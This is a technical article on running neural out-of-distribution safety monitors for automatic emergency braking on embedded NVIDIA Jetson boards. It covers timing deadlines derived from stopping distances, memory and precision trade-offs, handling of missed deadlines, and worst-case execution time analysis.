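# Running neural safety monitors on embedded CPUs and GPUs: deadlines, memory budgets and numerical precision

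## Neural safety monitors and the boards they run on

A neural safety monitor is a neural network that watches another component, or that component's inputs, and can trigger a safe action such as braking. Engineers add monitors to vehicles, robots and medical devices because a trained network gives an answer for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data. The monitor runs on a small computer inside the machine. It usually shares that computer with the network it watches, so both must fit in the computer's memory. Its alarm must also arrive while the machine can still act on it.

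Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, built a small automatic emergency braking system for a simulated car. One forward-facing camera feeds two networks. An object detector, YOLOv7-tiny, draws boxes around pedestrians and vehicles. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs alongside it as a safety monitor and flags images unlike the training data. The training images showed dry streets or very light rain, and the object detector gets worse as the rain gets heavier, so the monitor is meant to detect heavy rain. The car brakes if either network returns a 1.

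Because an alarm from either network stops the car, adding the monitor makes missed braking rarer but needless braking more common. When a pedestrian is in the road, the car now fails to brake only if both networks give a wrong or late answer (Yuhas and Easwaran discard late results and let the car drive on). When the road is clear, any alarm causes a needless stop, even if it correctly detects rain, and the driver behind may run into the car.

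### What the monitor computes

The monitor in this system is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder produces an approximate copy of the image from that code. *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran, 2022) uses an encoder for a small robot car that takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Four convolutional layers and four fully connected layers reduce the image to 36 latent dimensions. The encoder outputs a mean μ_j and a variance σ_j² for each dimension j, so the latent code describes 36 bell curves.

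Training penalises two things at once: the error in the redrawn image, and any drift of the bell curves away from a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift. For one dimension it is

D_j = ½ (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²),

which equals zero when μ_j = 0 and σ_j² = 1 and grows as the curve moves or changes width. A β-VAE multiplies this second penalty by a factor β, 2.32 in the robot car. The extra pressure encourages different latent dimensions to respond to different properties of the scene, for example one to rain and another to brightness.

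A developer can compute an alarm score from the output of either the decoder or the encoder. The decoder's score is the reconstruction error, which is the mean squared difference between the input image and its reconstruction. A network trained only on dry streets is expected to reconstruct a wet one badly. The encoder's score is the D_j of the latent dimension that responds most strongly to rain. Using this score skips the decoder, which is about half the network because it mirrors the encoder.

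There are reasons besides speed to use the latent code. In *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) regard detection from the VAE's output as error-prone, and they use the latent dimensions to identify which property of the scene has changed. A decision manager, which receives both the monitor's result and the main network's prediction, can then choose a suitable response, such as handing control back to a human driver.

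A raw score is hard to interpret on its own, so developers calibrate the detector by running the monitor on a set of normal images and storing the scores. When a new image arrives, the monitor computes the share of stored scores that are at least as high as the new one. If 20 of 2,000 calibration images scored at least as high, the share is 0.01, meaning that the monitor scored the new image as more unusual than 99% of the calibration images.

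An alarm on every such frame would mean a false alarm about every five seconds at 20 frames per second, because one normal frame in a hundred crosses the threshold by definition. The robot car's monitor therefore keeps a running statistic, called a martingale, which grows when small shares keep arriving and stays low when they are scattered. Yuhas and colleagues gave it a window of 20 frames, or one second of driving at their target rate. The window makes the alarm steadier, but evidence may take several frames to build up, which adds a delay on top of each frame's processing time.

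### The board

A system-on-chip (SoC) combines CPU cores, a GPU and often other accelerators on one chip, where they usually share one main memory. Most of the experiments described here use SoCs from NVIDIA's Jetson family. NVIDIA sells each SoC on a module, a small circuit board that also holds the memory. Manufacturers mount the module on a carrier board of their own design, while a developer kit comes with the carrier board already attached.

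The AGX Orin, for example, has a 12-core Arm CPU, a GPU with 2,048 cores, and unified memory, which the CPU and GPU share (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025, *Pagoda*). The GPU's cores are grouped into streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The full chip has 16 SMs (Ditty, 2022, *NVIDIA Orin System-on-Chip*), so each holds 128 cores. The GPU also has 64 tensor cores, which are circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation.

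The chip has two other accelerators outside the GPU. The deep learning accelerator (DLA) runs some neural networks, and the GPU runs any layers that the DLA cannot. The programmable vision accelerator (PVA) handles image-processing steps but does not run neural networks, as Prashanthi and colleagues note. The chip also has four small Arm cores, which Ditty calls a safety island. They run in lockstep, meaning that duplicate hardware executes the same instructions so that a fault shows up as a mismatch. A VAE would need far too much computation for these cores, but they could handle the last step, which turns two network outputs into a decision to brake.

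The accelerators differ between generations. The Jetson Nano has neither a DLA nor a PVA. For the Thor modules, NVIDIA lists a PVA but no DLA. A team that moved its monitor onto Orin's DLA to keep it off the busy GPU would have to run it on a different processor on Thor.

The table gives NVIDIA's figures. Those for the smallest board come from *Introducing the Ultimate Starter AI Computer* (2020), except the power range, which NVIDIA states for the 4 GB version of the same module. The other rows come from *Introduction to Jetson*, with SM counts calculated at 128 cores per SM.

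| Board | Memory | Memory bandwidth | GPU cores (SMs) | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jetson Nano 2 GB | 2 GB | 25.6 GB/s | 128 (1) | 5–10 W |
| Jetson Orin Nano 8 GB | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 1,024 (8) | 7–25 W |
| Jetson AGX Orin 64 GB | 64 GB | 204.8 GB/s | 2,048 (16) | 15–60 W |
| Jetson T4000 (Thor) | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 1,536 (12) | 40–70 W |
| Jetson T5000 (Thor) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 2,560 (20) | 40–130 W |

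From the first row to the last, memory grows 64-fold, the number of GPU cores 20-fold and memory bandwidth only about 11-fold. Bandwidth matters because a network has to fetch its weights and store its activations (the intermediate values between input and output) on every run, and it shares the bandwidth with every other program on the board.

The power column gives a range because the owner can change the clock speeds and switch off CPU cores. Prashanthi and colleagues count 18,086 such power modes on the AGX Orin. They ran BERT Large, a language network with 340 million parameters, on batches of 32 inputs. A batch took 1,919 ms at 62.2 W in the fastest mode and 16,677 ms at 15.6 W in a slow one. A timing for the AGX Orin is therefore of little use to an engineer without the power mode.

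Many of the early experiments on embedded monitors, between 2021 and 2023, used the 2 GB Jetson Nano, and Rahiminasab and colleagues still tested on a Jetson Nano in 2025. The Nano is very small by current standards, but memory in the smallest boards is not increasing quickly. In August 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced a successor to the Orin Nano, due in the first half of 2027, which will also have 8 GB. In July 2026 NVIDIA announced two smaller Thor modules, with 32 GB and 16 GB, due in the first quarter of 2027.

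### From camera to alarm

Every monitor of this kind has three stages: preprocessing, inference and postprocessing. Work moves back and forth between the CPU and GPU.

The camera driver first places a frame in main memory. CPU code then shrinks it to the size the network expects, converts the colours if necessary and rescales the pixel values. Some monitors need heavier preprocessing. Yuhas and colleagues also tested a monitor for unusual motion, which requires software to compute optical flow (the apparent movement of each part of the picture between frames) before any network can start.

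Next, the prepared image has to reach memory that the GPU can use. A desktop computer would copy it to the graphics card's separate memory. On a Jetson, the CPU and GPU share the same memory chips, though software written for desktops often makes the copy anyway. A 224 × 224 colour image takes up 0.6 MB in 32-bit numbers, so reading and rewriting it at the Nano's peak bandwidth takes only about 0.05 ms. Copying becomes slow when memory runs out and the operating system starts moving data to and from swap space. Yuhas and colleagues split the monitor into a chain of separate processes on the Nano, hoping to process more frames per second, but throughput did not improve. They blame swapping for this result.

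Then the CPU launches kernels, which are functions that run on the GPU. Each network layer needs one or more of them. The CPU puts the kernels in a queue and the GPU works through it, spreading each kernel over its SMs. With a small network, launching the kernels can take as long as the arithmetic. A monitor that runs on the GPU therefore still depends on the CPU. If other programs keep the CPU cores busy, the kernels enter the queue late and the GPU sits idle while it waits.

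An inference engine, such as TensorRT or ONNX Runtime, is software that prepares a trained network for particular hardware and runs it there. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* describes two phases. In the build phase, TensorRT times the available kernels on the target GPU and selects the fastest for each layer. At runtime, the application loads and executes the compiled file, which NVIDIA confusingly calls an "engine". Because the choice of kernels depends on timings from one particular GPU, developers should build on the board that will run the monitor, or on an identical one.

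The developer also decides which number format the network will use.

- FP32, the usual format for training, stores each number in 32 bits and keeps about seven significant decimal digits.
- FP16 needs half the space and keeps about three digits, over a much narrower range.
- INT8 stores an integer from −128 to 127, and a scale factor links the integers to the real values they stand for.

Using fewer bits per number reduces the data to be moved and, on hardware built for it, increases the number of operations per second. Ditty reports that the Orin GPU's ordinary cores peak at 5.3 trillion operations per second in FP32 and 10.6 trillion in FP16. For deep-learning arithmetic, the GPU peaks at 85 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 170 trillion in INT8. A small monitor that spends much of its time on preprocessing and kernel launches will speed up much less than these peaks suggest.

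When the last kernel finishes, the CPU reads the output and postprocesses it. For the VAE monitor, the CPU computes D_j, compares it with the stored calibration scores, updates the martingale and checks the alarm threshold. This takes nearly the same amount of work for every image. The object detector's postprocessing varies more. The detector proposes many overlapping boxes, and a filtering step called non-max suppression keeps the best ones, so a crowded street takes longer than an empty road. Finally, the software sends its result to the code that controls the brakes.

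### Why the monitor shares the board

A second board for the monitor would remove much of the competition between the two networks, but it would add power consumption, weight, expense and a second camera connection. Yuhas and Easwaran instead required the object detector and monitor together to be a drop-in replacement for the object detector alone, using no more GPU time on average, because other software in the car depended on what was left. On the 2 GB Nano, the object detector alone occupied the GPU for nearly all of each quarter-second period. The two networks had to take turns on the GPU, and either could make the other late.

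Many teams can buy a larger module if they run short of memory, but there is commercial pressure to use smaller ones. NVIDIA markets its upcoming 32 GB module partly as a way to save money while memory prices are high. It reports that robot makers including UBTech and Agile Robots cut memory use by up to 15 GB to move from a 64 GB module to a 32 GB one. A monitor added late in such a project has to fit in the memory that remains.

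A monitor that shares a board with an object detector can also share some of its faults. NVIDIA warns that after certain GPU errors, every later GPU call from the same process fails until that process restarts. If the detector and the monitor run in one process, such an error in the detector can disable the monitor just when the car needs it. Running them in separate processes protects against this but uses more memory.

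A remote server could run a far larger monitor than any Jetson, but the network delay rules it out for most moving machines. Yuhas and colleagues calculate that a car at 100 km/h travels 28 m while a monitor takes one second to answer and 2.8 m while it takes 100 ms. Each 100 ms of network round trip would add another 2.8 m to the distance travelled while the server computes. Sending the uncompressed 800 × 600 colour frames from the emergency-braking experiment would also require about 350 megabits per second at the camera's 30 frames per second, or 46 at the four frames per second that the Nano processed. Compression would reduce the data rate, but it takes time and alters the pixels that the monitor judges.

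Losing the connection is the harder problem. A car that loses it in a tunnel must either drive on without its monitor or treat every dropout as an alarm and stop, so a car needs the monitor on board. Both objections are weaker for a slow robot on a wired factory network, where a server may be good enough.

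## Where a deadline comes from and when an answer counts as late

A monitor's deadline depends on how far ahead the camera can see and how much road the car needs to stop. At 100 km/h the car covers another 2.8 m for every 100 ms that the monitor takes. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, write the stopping distance as

d = v²/(2a) + vL,

where v is the speed, a the deceleration and L the whole delay from sensing to braking. If a hazard becomes visible at distance D, the car stops in time only if d is no greater than D. Rearranging gives the longest delay the car can afford:

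L ≤ D/v − v/(2a).

The camera, the monitor and the brakes all use part of L, so the monitor's deadline is what remains after subtracting the other two.

### A time budget at 100 km/h

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane and speed without the driver's input. To drive itself at 100 km/h, such a car needs a forward detection range of at least 90 m, based on braking at 5 m/s². Braking takes up 77.2 m of that, which leaves 12.8 m before braking must start. At 100 km/h, the car covers that distance in 462 ms.

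A camera that takes 30 frames per second may capture a new hazard up to 33 ms late. Brakes also need time to build up force. For ordinary passenger cars, UN Regulation No 13-H allows a stopping distance of 0.1v + 0.006v² metres, with v in km/h, according to a comparison on GlobalAutoRegs. Under the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, this distance starts when the driver begins to operate the brake, so it excludes thinking time. The first term equals 0.36 s of travel at the initial speed, used here as a cautious allowance for slow brakes. The second term corresponds to a deceleration of 6.43 m/s².

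| | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 6.43 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard becomes visible at | 90 m | 90 m |
| Braking distance | 77.2 m | 60.0 m |
| Time left at 100 km/h | 462 ms | 1,080 ms |
| Wait for the next frame | 33 ms | 33 ms |
| Brake build-up | 360 ms | 360 ms |
| Left for the monitor | 69 ms | 687 ms |

If the car brakes slightly harder, the monitor has ten times as long to finish. A deadline is therefore hard to interpret without its braking assumption. The 69 ms may be too long, because the regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can recognise a target and generate a control signal. On a strict reading, the monitor has to finish before the car reaches the 90 m point.

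Rain shortens the deadline, even for a monitor that is meant to detect rain. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives a stopping distance from 48 km/h of about 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet, including a one-second reaction time. Braking from 100 km/h with the same wet-road friction takes about 157 m, so no monitor is fast enough for a hazard at 90 m. The car would have to slow to about 72 km/h to restore the 462 ms deadline. The United Nations regulation therefore requires the system to adapt its maximum speed to how far it can see and how hard it can brake.

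In traffic, the car behind has more room to stop because a moving car ahead also needs some distance to stop. *VLM-CASE* (2026) subtracts that distance from the stopping distance of the car behind, but also assumes that the car behind may accelerate until it responds. At 100 km/h, with acceleration of 2 m/s² followed by braking at 5 m/s², half a second of delay adds 19.8 m to the stopping distance, compared with 13.9 m if the car holds its speed during the delay.

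Manufacturers may soon have to justify more of these numbers themselves. A UN forum has adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Minutes from March on GlobalAutoRegs describe the drafts as relying more on the manufacturer's safety case than on strict pass/fail criteria.

### Deadlines without a formula

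The formula describes one stop on a straight road. Weng and Yun also tested delay in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a network that steers, accelerates and brakes. With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed at least 11 of 12 runs in every configuration. Performance dropped sharply at around 150 ms, and at 200 ms the car completed at most one run and collided in ten or more. Weng and Yun also lengthened the interval between commands as they increased the delay, so the drop reflects less frequent commands as well as older images. A monitor that only decides whether to brake might tolerate longer delays.

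Latency can also delay a warning by more than the latency itself. In a simulated right turn in *LAVQA* (2025), 100 ms of latency delayed the recognition of high risk by 0.29 s, and 200 ms delayed it by 0.75 s. At 300 ms or more, the estimated risk did not cross the danger threshold before the collision.

A robot arm has no stopping distance from which to calculate a deadline, so *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) finds the deadline by experiment. The method saves the state of a simulated robot at regular steps, restarts it several times from each save, and looks for the latest save from which the robot still has at least an even chance of success. In one failed run, with a limit of 220 steps, that save was at step 48. The deadline depends on what the robot can do after the alarm. Of 66 failures, 14 had such a save if the robot carried on as before, and 34 had one if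 it could also try a scripted recovery movement.

### Execution time, response time and throughput

A deadline limits response time, which developers often confuse with execution time. The timeline below follows four frames through a monitor that needs 60 ms of processor time per frame. The camera releases a frame (makes it available for processing) every 100 ms, and each frame's deadline is 100 ms after its release.

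| Frame | Released | Started | Interrupted for | Finished | Response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 ms | 10 ms | 0 ms | 70 ms | 70 ms |
| 2 | 100 ms | 130 ms | 20 ms | 210 ms | 110 ms (late) |
| 3 | 200 ms | 210 ms | 0 ms | 270 ms | 70 ms |
| 4 | 300 ms | 300 ms | 0 ms | 360 ms | 60 ms |

The execution time is 60 ms in every row. Frame 2 is late because another program occupied the processor for 30 ms before the monitor could start, then interrupted it for another 20 ms. The response times range from 60 to 110 ms, so the jitter is 50 ms. The period (the interval between releases) is 100 ms, and the throughput is ten results per second. On a real board the execution time varies too, and engineers need an upper bound on it.

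If a hazard appears just after the camera captures frame 1, it is first visible in frame 2, and the monitor's answer arrives 210 ms after the hazard appears. The longest delay from event to answer is therefore one period plus the response time, which is why the budget at 100 km/h included a full frame interval.

If the camera released a frame every 50 ms instead, each frame would wait 10 ms longer than the one before. After 100 frames the monitor would be a second behind. Developers can avoid this backlog by processing only the newest frame and dropping the others.

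Pipelining is another way to keep up. A developer might split the 60 ms of work into three 20 ms stages, each on its own processor, so that the first stage can start a new frame while the other two process older ones. This raises the maximum throughput from about 17 to 50 frames per second. Each frame still takes 60 ms, plus the time to pass data between stages, so pipelining shortens the response time only if it removes a backlog. On both the Jetson Nano and a Raspberry Pi, Yuhas and colleagues found that their chained VAE monitor responded more slowly than the single-process versions at every precision they tried. Running two parts of the same frame's work at once, however, can shorten the response time. The motion monitor built by Yuhas and colleagues, for example, has two encoders that can run on separate CPU cores.

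### Waiting for evidence

A monitor that pools evidence over several frames adds a delay that faster inference cannot remove. The robot car's window of 20 frames lasts one second, during which a car at 100 km/h would travel 28 m. At four frames per second, the same window would last five seconds.

The alarm can sound before the whole window fills with strange frames. In a simplified example, the alarm sounds when a martingale that starts at 1 reaches 100. Ville's inequality means that the chance of this ever happening on normal data is at most 1%. If every strange frame doubles the martingale, it passes 100 on the seventh strange frame, 300 ms after the first at 20 frames per second. If every strange frame multiplies it by only 1.3, the alarm sounds on the eighteenth, after 850 ms. A developer who accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm can lower the threshold to 10, which cuts these delays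 to 150 and 400 ms.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies a bound of this kind to a whole episode of operation. One setting makes the bound stricter early in the episode, which reduces early false alarms but increases the evidence needed to detect an early hazard.

Work on robot arms shows a similar trade-off. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares the time of each alarm with the start of the failure, as estimated by the language model GPT-5.2. The existing monitor SAFE-MLP raised its alarms after the failure had begun in three of four settings, and in one of those three the lag averaged 27% of the run's length. Some of the monitors that *ReAP* (2026) compares with its own warned earlier but raised substantially more false alarms.

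The delay matters less when the unusual condition lasts. Heavy rain usually begins well before a particular pedestrian steps into the road, so even a slow monitor may already have stopped the car. Sudden events leave less time. When a slower car cuts in, the United Nations regulation requires the automated car to avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where v_rel is the closing speed. The first term covers braking, which leaves 0.35 s for everything else. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. In the tightest case, the automated car therefore has 1.07 s from the first visible movement, and a one-second window would use nearly all of it.

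### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Engineers classify deadlines by the consequences of missing them. Missing a hard deadline even once counts as a system failure. A result that misses a firm deadline is worthless, but the system can tolerate an occasional miss. A result that misses a soft deadline keeps some of its value, but loses more the later it arrives.

Emergency braking does not fit neatly into one class. Yuhas and Easwaran's simulated car discards late results, which makes its deadline firm, but braking after a late alarm can still greatly reduce the impact speed. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a, starting a time Δ too late, reaches the obstacle at √(2avΔ). In the example with braking at 5 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at 19 km/h after a 100 ms delay and at 42 km/h after a 500 ms delay, compared with 100 km/h if it does not brake. A firm deadline makes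 a system easier to analyse, but discarding a late alarm can turn a low-speed collision into a high-speed one, unless the next frame triggers another alarm in time.

### What to do when the monitor is late

The designer has to decide in advance what the machine will do without an answer. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying a response and a deadline for every monitored condition, and how the monitor should behave when its information is stale or its service stops.

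The simplest policy is to ignore the missing answer and drive on. This causes no extra stops, but the car has no monitor for that frame. Late answers may also come at bad moments, because a crowded street gives the object detector more work and leaves less processor time for the monitor.

When the monitor misses a deadline, reusing its last answer helps if that answer was an alarm, because the brakes stay on. If the last answer was "clear", reusing it has the same effect as ignoring the missed deadline. Stored answers need an age limit. Without one, if the monitor's software stops working while the road is empty, the car will keep reusing "clear" indefinitely.

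Treating a missed deadline as an alarm protects the pedestrian, but causes a needless stop at every timing fault. At 20 frames per second, a monitor that is late once in 100,000 frames would stop the car about every 83 minutes. For robots, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate that, if every alarm means stopping and starting the task again, false alarms are acceptable in only 2.0–3.3% of otherwise successful runs, even with a detector that recognises every failure at once. With 25 checks per run, being late on one check in a thousand would cause false alarms in about 2.5% of those runs.

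One compromise is to sound the alarm only after several missed deadlines in a row. At ten frames per second, waiting for three misses adds 300 ms, in which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 8.3 m.

*Maxwait* (Paladino, Li and Lee, 2026) describes an emergency-braking program in which the brakes must start within 50 ms of detection. The program's handler for late sensor data could discard an occasional late message, and disable the system and request maintenance if messages were often late. But the handler runs only when a late message arrives, so a dead sensor would never trigger it. The program therefore also has a timer that checks every 50 ms whether the expected data is there. The timer needs a working processor of its own, and a safety island like Orin's would be a sensible place for it.

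Some machines can wait indefinitely for a safety check. Paladino and colleagues give the example of an aircraft door that must not open until a camera has checked for a ramp, because opening it too early could release the evacuation slide. A car travelling at 100 km/h can't wait indefinitely for an answer.

### The Duckiebot experiments of 2021 and 2022

Two early experiments show how these delays add up on real hardware. Both used a Duckiebot, a small robot car for teaching and research.

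Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, ran a VAE monitor on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a small computer with a four-core CPU. The robot started 70 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it, and the monitor had to stop it in time. It did so in 35 of 40 runs (87.5%), which covered four kinds of obstacle. Because there were so few runs, the 95% confidence interval spans roughly 74% to 95%. Every run had an obstacle, so the success rate does not measure how often the monitor would stop the robot needlessly on a clear track.

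In all five collisions, the camera captured an image that scored above the alarm threshold before the robot reached the obstacle, but the monitor produced the score only after the impact. The monitor's median execution time was about 0.54 s. The camera took about 16 frames in that time, and the monitor processed only the newest one. The last two executions before each collision both took longer than the median, and in the worst case they took 1.20 s and then 1.33 s. An obstacle that appeared just after the first of these began could have gone unnoticed for about 2.5 s.

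Yuhas and colleagues suspected the operating system, a version of Linux without real-time scheduling. Passing images and motor commands between programs took very little time by comparison. They suggested lowering the alarm threshold or slowing the robot, and noted that a lower threshold would cause more false alarms.

The next year, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Detection on a Mobile Robot*, acknowledged that the earlier detector had missed its real-time constraints. They moved to a 2 GB Jetson Nano with a real-time version of Linux, and used confetti as snow. The new monitor looked for unusual motion, and shared the board with a lane follower and an object detector. Both networks ran in 8-bit arithmetic on the CPU. Alone, the monitor took 53.3 ms on average, the lane follower 40.1 ms and the object detector 163.4 ms. (The 53.3 ms belongs to a version with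 five motion fields as input, although the text describes the chosen version as having ten.)

When the monitor, lane follower and object detector ran together, Yuhas and Easwaran reported only that the monitor always responded in under 800 ms, which is 15 times its average execution time when run alone. The monitor stopped the robot before it hit anything or left the road, and the lane follower still met its deadlines. The object detector slowed down the most. Yuhas and Easwaran call 800 ms a success, but they do not derive it from the robot's speed and stopping distance, so it is hard to tell how much margin the robot had.

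Yuhas and Easwaran suspected two causes for the slowdown. The processor was almost fully used, so each task had to wait for the others. The three tasks had also filled the 2 GB of memory, so the operating system had to keep swapping data in and out. They did not test the two causes separately, though the remedies differ. A faster processor would shorten the waits but do little about the swapping.

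## Measuring execution time and bounding the worst case

A developer has to show that the monitor will meet its deadline. The developer starts with the worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest the monitor can take to execute on the given hardware, excluding time spent waiting or interrupted.

Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, timed eleven programs from a self-driving system, mainly on a Jetson AGX Xavier, Orin's predecessor. LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, took 82 ms on average. More than 95% of its runs finished within 160 ms, but the longest took 340 ms. LaneNet's worst-case execution time (WCET) is therefore at least 340 ms, and the measurements cannot show how much higher it is.

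The average is useful for planning throughput but hides the slow runs. P99 latency hides the slowest 1%, which at ten frames per second is 360 runs an hour. The longest observed time is a lower bound on the WCET, whereas a sound analysis produces an upper bound. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues complain in their 2008 survey, *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, that the literature often uses "WCET" for estimates as well as for the true value. Developers should treat a "measured WCET" in a data sheet as the longest observed time.

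### Why a fixed-size network varies in time

A typical image network does the same number of multiplications for every image, and much of the variation in execution time comes from the CPU code around the network. Faster R-CNN, for example, proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, and the number of proposals varies. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the number of objects it detected and its postprocessing time. YOLOv3 evaluates a fixed set of boxes in a single stage, and its total time depended mostly on inference. The gap between its fastest and slowest runs was 57 ms, compared with 128 ms for Faster R-CNN.

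When Liu and colleagues added artificial rain to the images, Faster R-CNN's average time fell from 321 ms on dry images to 309 ms in the heaviest rain, because it proposed fewer objects. The time for PINet, another lane-finding network, fell from 229 to 190 ms. A developer who tests a rain monitor and an object detector together only on rainy images would underestimate the detector's time on a clear, crowded street.

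Capping the number of boxes limits this variation. *BlitzNet* (2017) describes a detector that keeps only the 400 highest-scoring boxes per class before non-max suppression, with little effect on accuracy. Since non-max suppression compares boxes in pairs, 400 boxes need at most 79,800 comparisons. Without a cap, the worst case depends on how many boxes the network can produce.

A VAE monitor has no boxes to filter, so more of its variation comes from the hardware. A run finishes sooner when its data is in a cache (a small, fast memory close to the processor) than when the data has to come from main memory. Clock speeds change too. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026), a small network took 88.8 µs on a CPU core when it ran 1,000 times a second, but 228 µs at 400 times a second, because the core slowed down under light load. The CPU also adds jitter when it launches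 work on the GPU. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026), starting each inference from the GPU instead of the CPU reduced the standard deviation by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 for three image networks.

### The same network, compiled three times

Recompiling a network can change both its speed and its output. In *Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs*, Shafi, Pandit and colleagues used TensorRT to compile each of ten networks three times on an AGX Xavier, with the same trained weights and FP16 precision each time. The table gives the average inference time for five of the networks.

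| Network | Build 1 | Build 2 | Build 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SqueezeNet | 4.03 ms | 4.09 ms | 4.16 ms |
| ResNet-18 | 3.93 ms | 5.34 ms | 6.21 ms |
| YOLOv2 | 4.97 ms | 6.45 ms | 7.87 ms |
| VGG-16 | 8.82 ms | 11.12 ms | 13.87 ms |
| Inception v3 | 15.45 ms | 13.04 ms | 18.22 ms |

The slowest build of ResNet-18 took 58% longer to run than the fastest. Shafi and colleagues attribute this to the way TensorRT chooses kernels. The candidates for a layer are often so close in speed that small timing errors change which one TensorRT picks. For one layer, a kernel measured 10% faster than another in one build and 0.2% slower in the next.

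There is good evidence that the timing differences between builds come from different kernel choices. When Shafi and colleagues saved the kernel choices from one build and reused them in later ones, the average times agreed to within 0.02 ms. However, swapping kernels of nearly equal speed should not slow a whole network by half, and automatic clock scaling was on during these tests, which may have widened the gaps.

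Any two of the three ResNet-18 builds on the AGX Xavier also gave different top labels for 183 to 243 test images. Across the networks tested, the top label differed between builds for 0.1% to 0.8% of predictions, although some pairs of builds gave the same label for every image. In a sample of the cases where labels differed, the class probabilities changed by only 0.001 to 0.007, but that was enough to change the top label when two classes were almost tied. Compiling in FP32 did not solve the problem, but reusing the saved kernel choices made all the labels match.

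A monitor's score can cross its alarm threshold in the same way. Developers should therefore calibrate and time the detector using the exact compiled file that the vehicle will run. If they rebuild the network after a software update, they should repeat both steps unless the build reuses the saved choices and a check confirms that the outputs match.

### Static analysis

Static analysis calculates an upper bound without running the program. The tool aiT, as Wilhelm and colleagues describe it, works in four steps:

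1. It reads the machine code and reconstructs the control-flow graph, a map of which blocks of instructions can follow which.
2. It calculates the range of values that each variable can take. These ranges limit how often loops can repeat and rule out some paths.
3. Using a model of the processor, it works out which memory accesses are certain to find their data in the cache, and how instructions overlap. The result is an upper bound on the time for each block.
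4. It searches for the most expensive path through the program.

The last step maximises the sum of x_i t_i, where t_i is the time bound for block i and x_i is the number of times that block runs. The constraints are the loop limits and the rule that the program enters each block as often as it leaves it. In the survey's example, a loop test takes 3 units of time and the longest pass through the loop, including the test, takes 31. If the test runs at most 100 times, the program makes 99 full passes and one final test, so the bound is 99 × 31 + 3 = 3,072 units.

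The bound depends on the accuracy of the processor model, and assuming the slowest case for each instruction can underestimate the total time. On the Motorola ColdFire 5307, finding an instruction in the cache could make the whole program slower, an effect called a timing anomaly. The processor used the time it saved to fetch instructions from a branch that the program did not take, and these displaced useful ones from the cache. An analysis of such a processor may have to follow both possibilities at every uncertain step.

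A neural network's arithmetic is well suited to static analysis, because the layer sizes fix the number of loop iterations. A Jetson's processor is harder to model, because NVIDIA does not publish a full account of how the GPU distributes work over its SMs or orders competing memory requests. NVIDIA also supplies many of its kernels as compiled code without the source. According to *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026), this black-box behaviour makes timing analysis more pessimistic. An analyst could assume that every memory request waits as long as possible, but the resulting bound might be far longer than any useful deadline.

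*Probabilistic Worst-Case Timing Analysis* (Cazorla, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2019) reports that engineers can fill the gaps in their knowledge of the hardware with measurements and reverse engineering. The bound then depends on guesses about the hardware, however rigorous the mathematics. Static analysis is more practical for short programs on simple processors, where Cazorla and colleagues say engineers prefer it for the most critical functions. The final braking decision would be a good candidate for static analysis if it ran on Orin's safety island.

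### Measurement and hybrid methods

The common alternative is to run the program on many inputs, take the longest time and add a margin, for example 20%. Hamburg University of Technology's *Overview on Static Timing Analysis* rejects this as highly unsafe because nothing guarantees that the test inputs trigger the worst case. Execution time can also vary between builds. Adding 20% to the first ResNet-18 build's average time gives 4.7 ms, but the third build averaged 6.2 ms.

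Hybrid methods combine measurements with an analysis of the program's structure. Rapita Systems' *Importance of Worst-Case Execution Time* describes how such tools work. The developer measures short stretches of code on the real board and records how often the loops repeat. The tool then determines which stretches can form a complete path and combines their times to estimate how long the slowest path takes.

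Suppose a detector's longest measured times are 6 ms for preprocessing and 45 ms for the network, and comparing two boxes takes at most 50 ns. With 400 boxes in a single class, non-max suppression could need 79,800 comparisons, which would take about 4 ms. The total estimate is therefore 55 ms. It covers this crowded case even if no test image produced more than 60 boxes, whereas a purely measured maximum would not.

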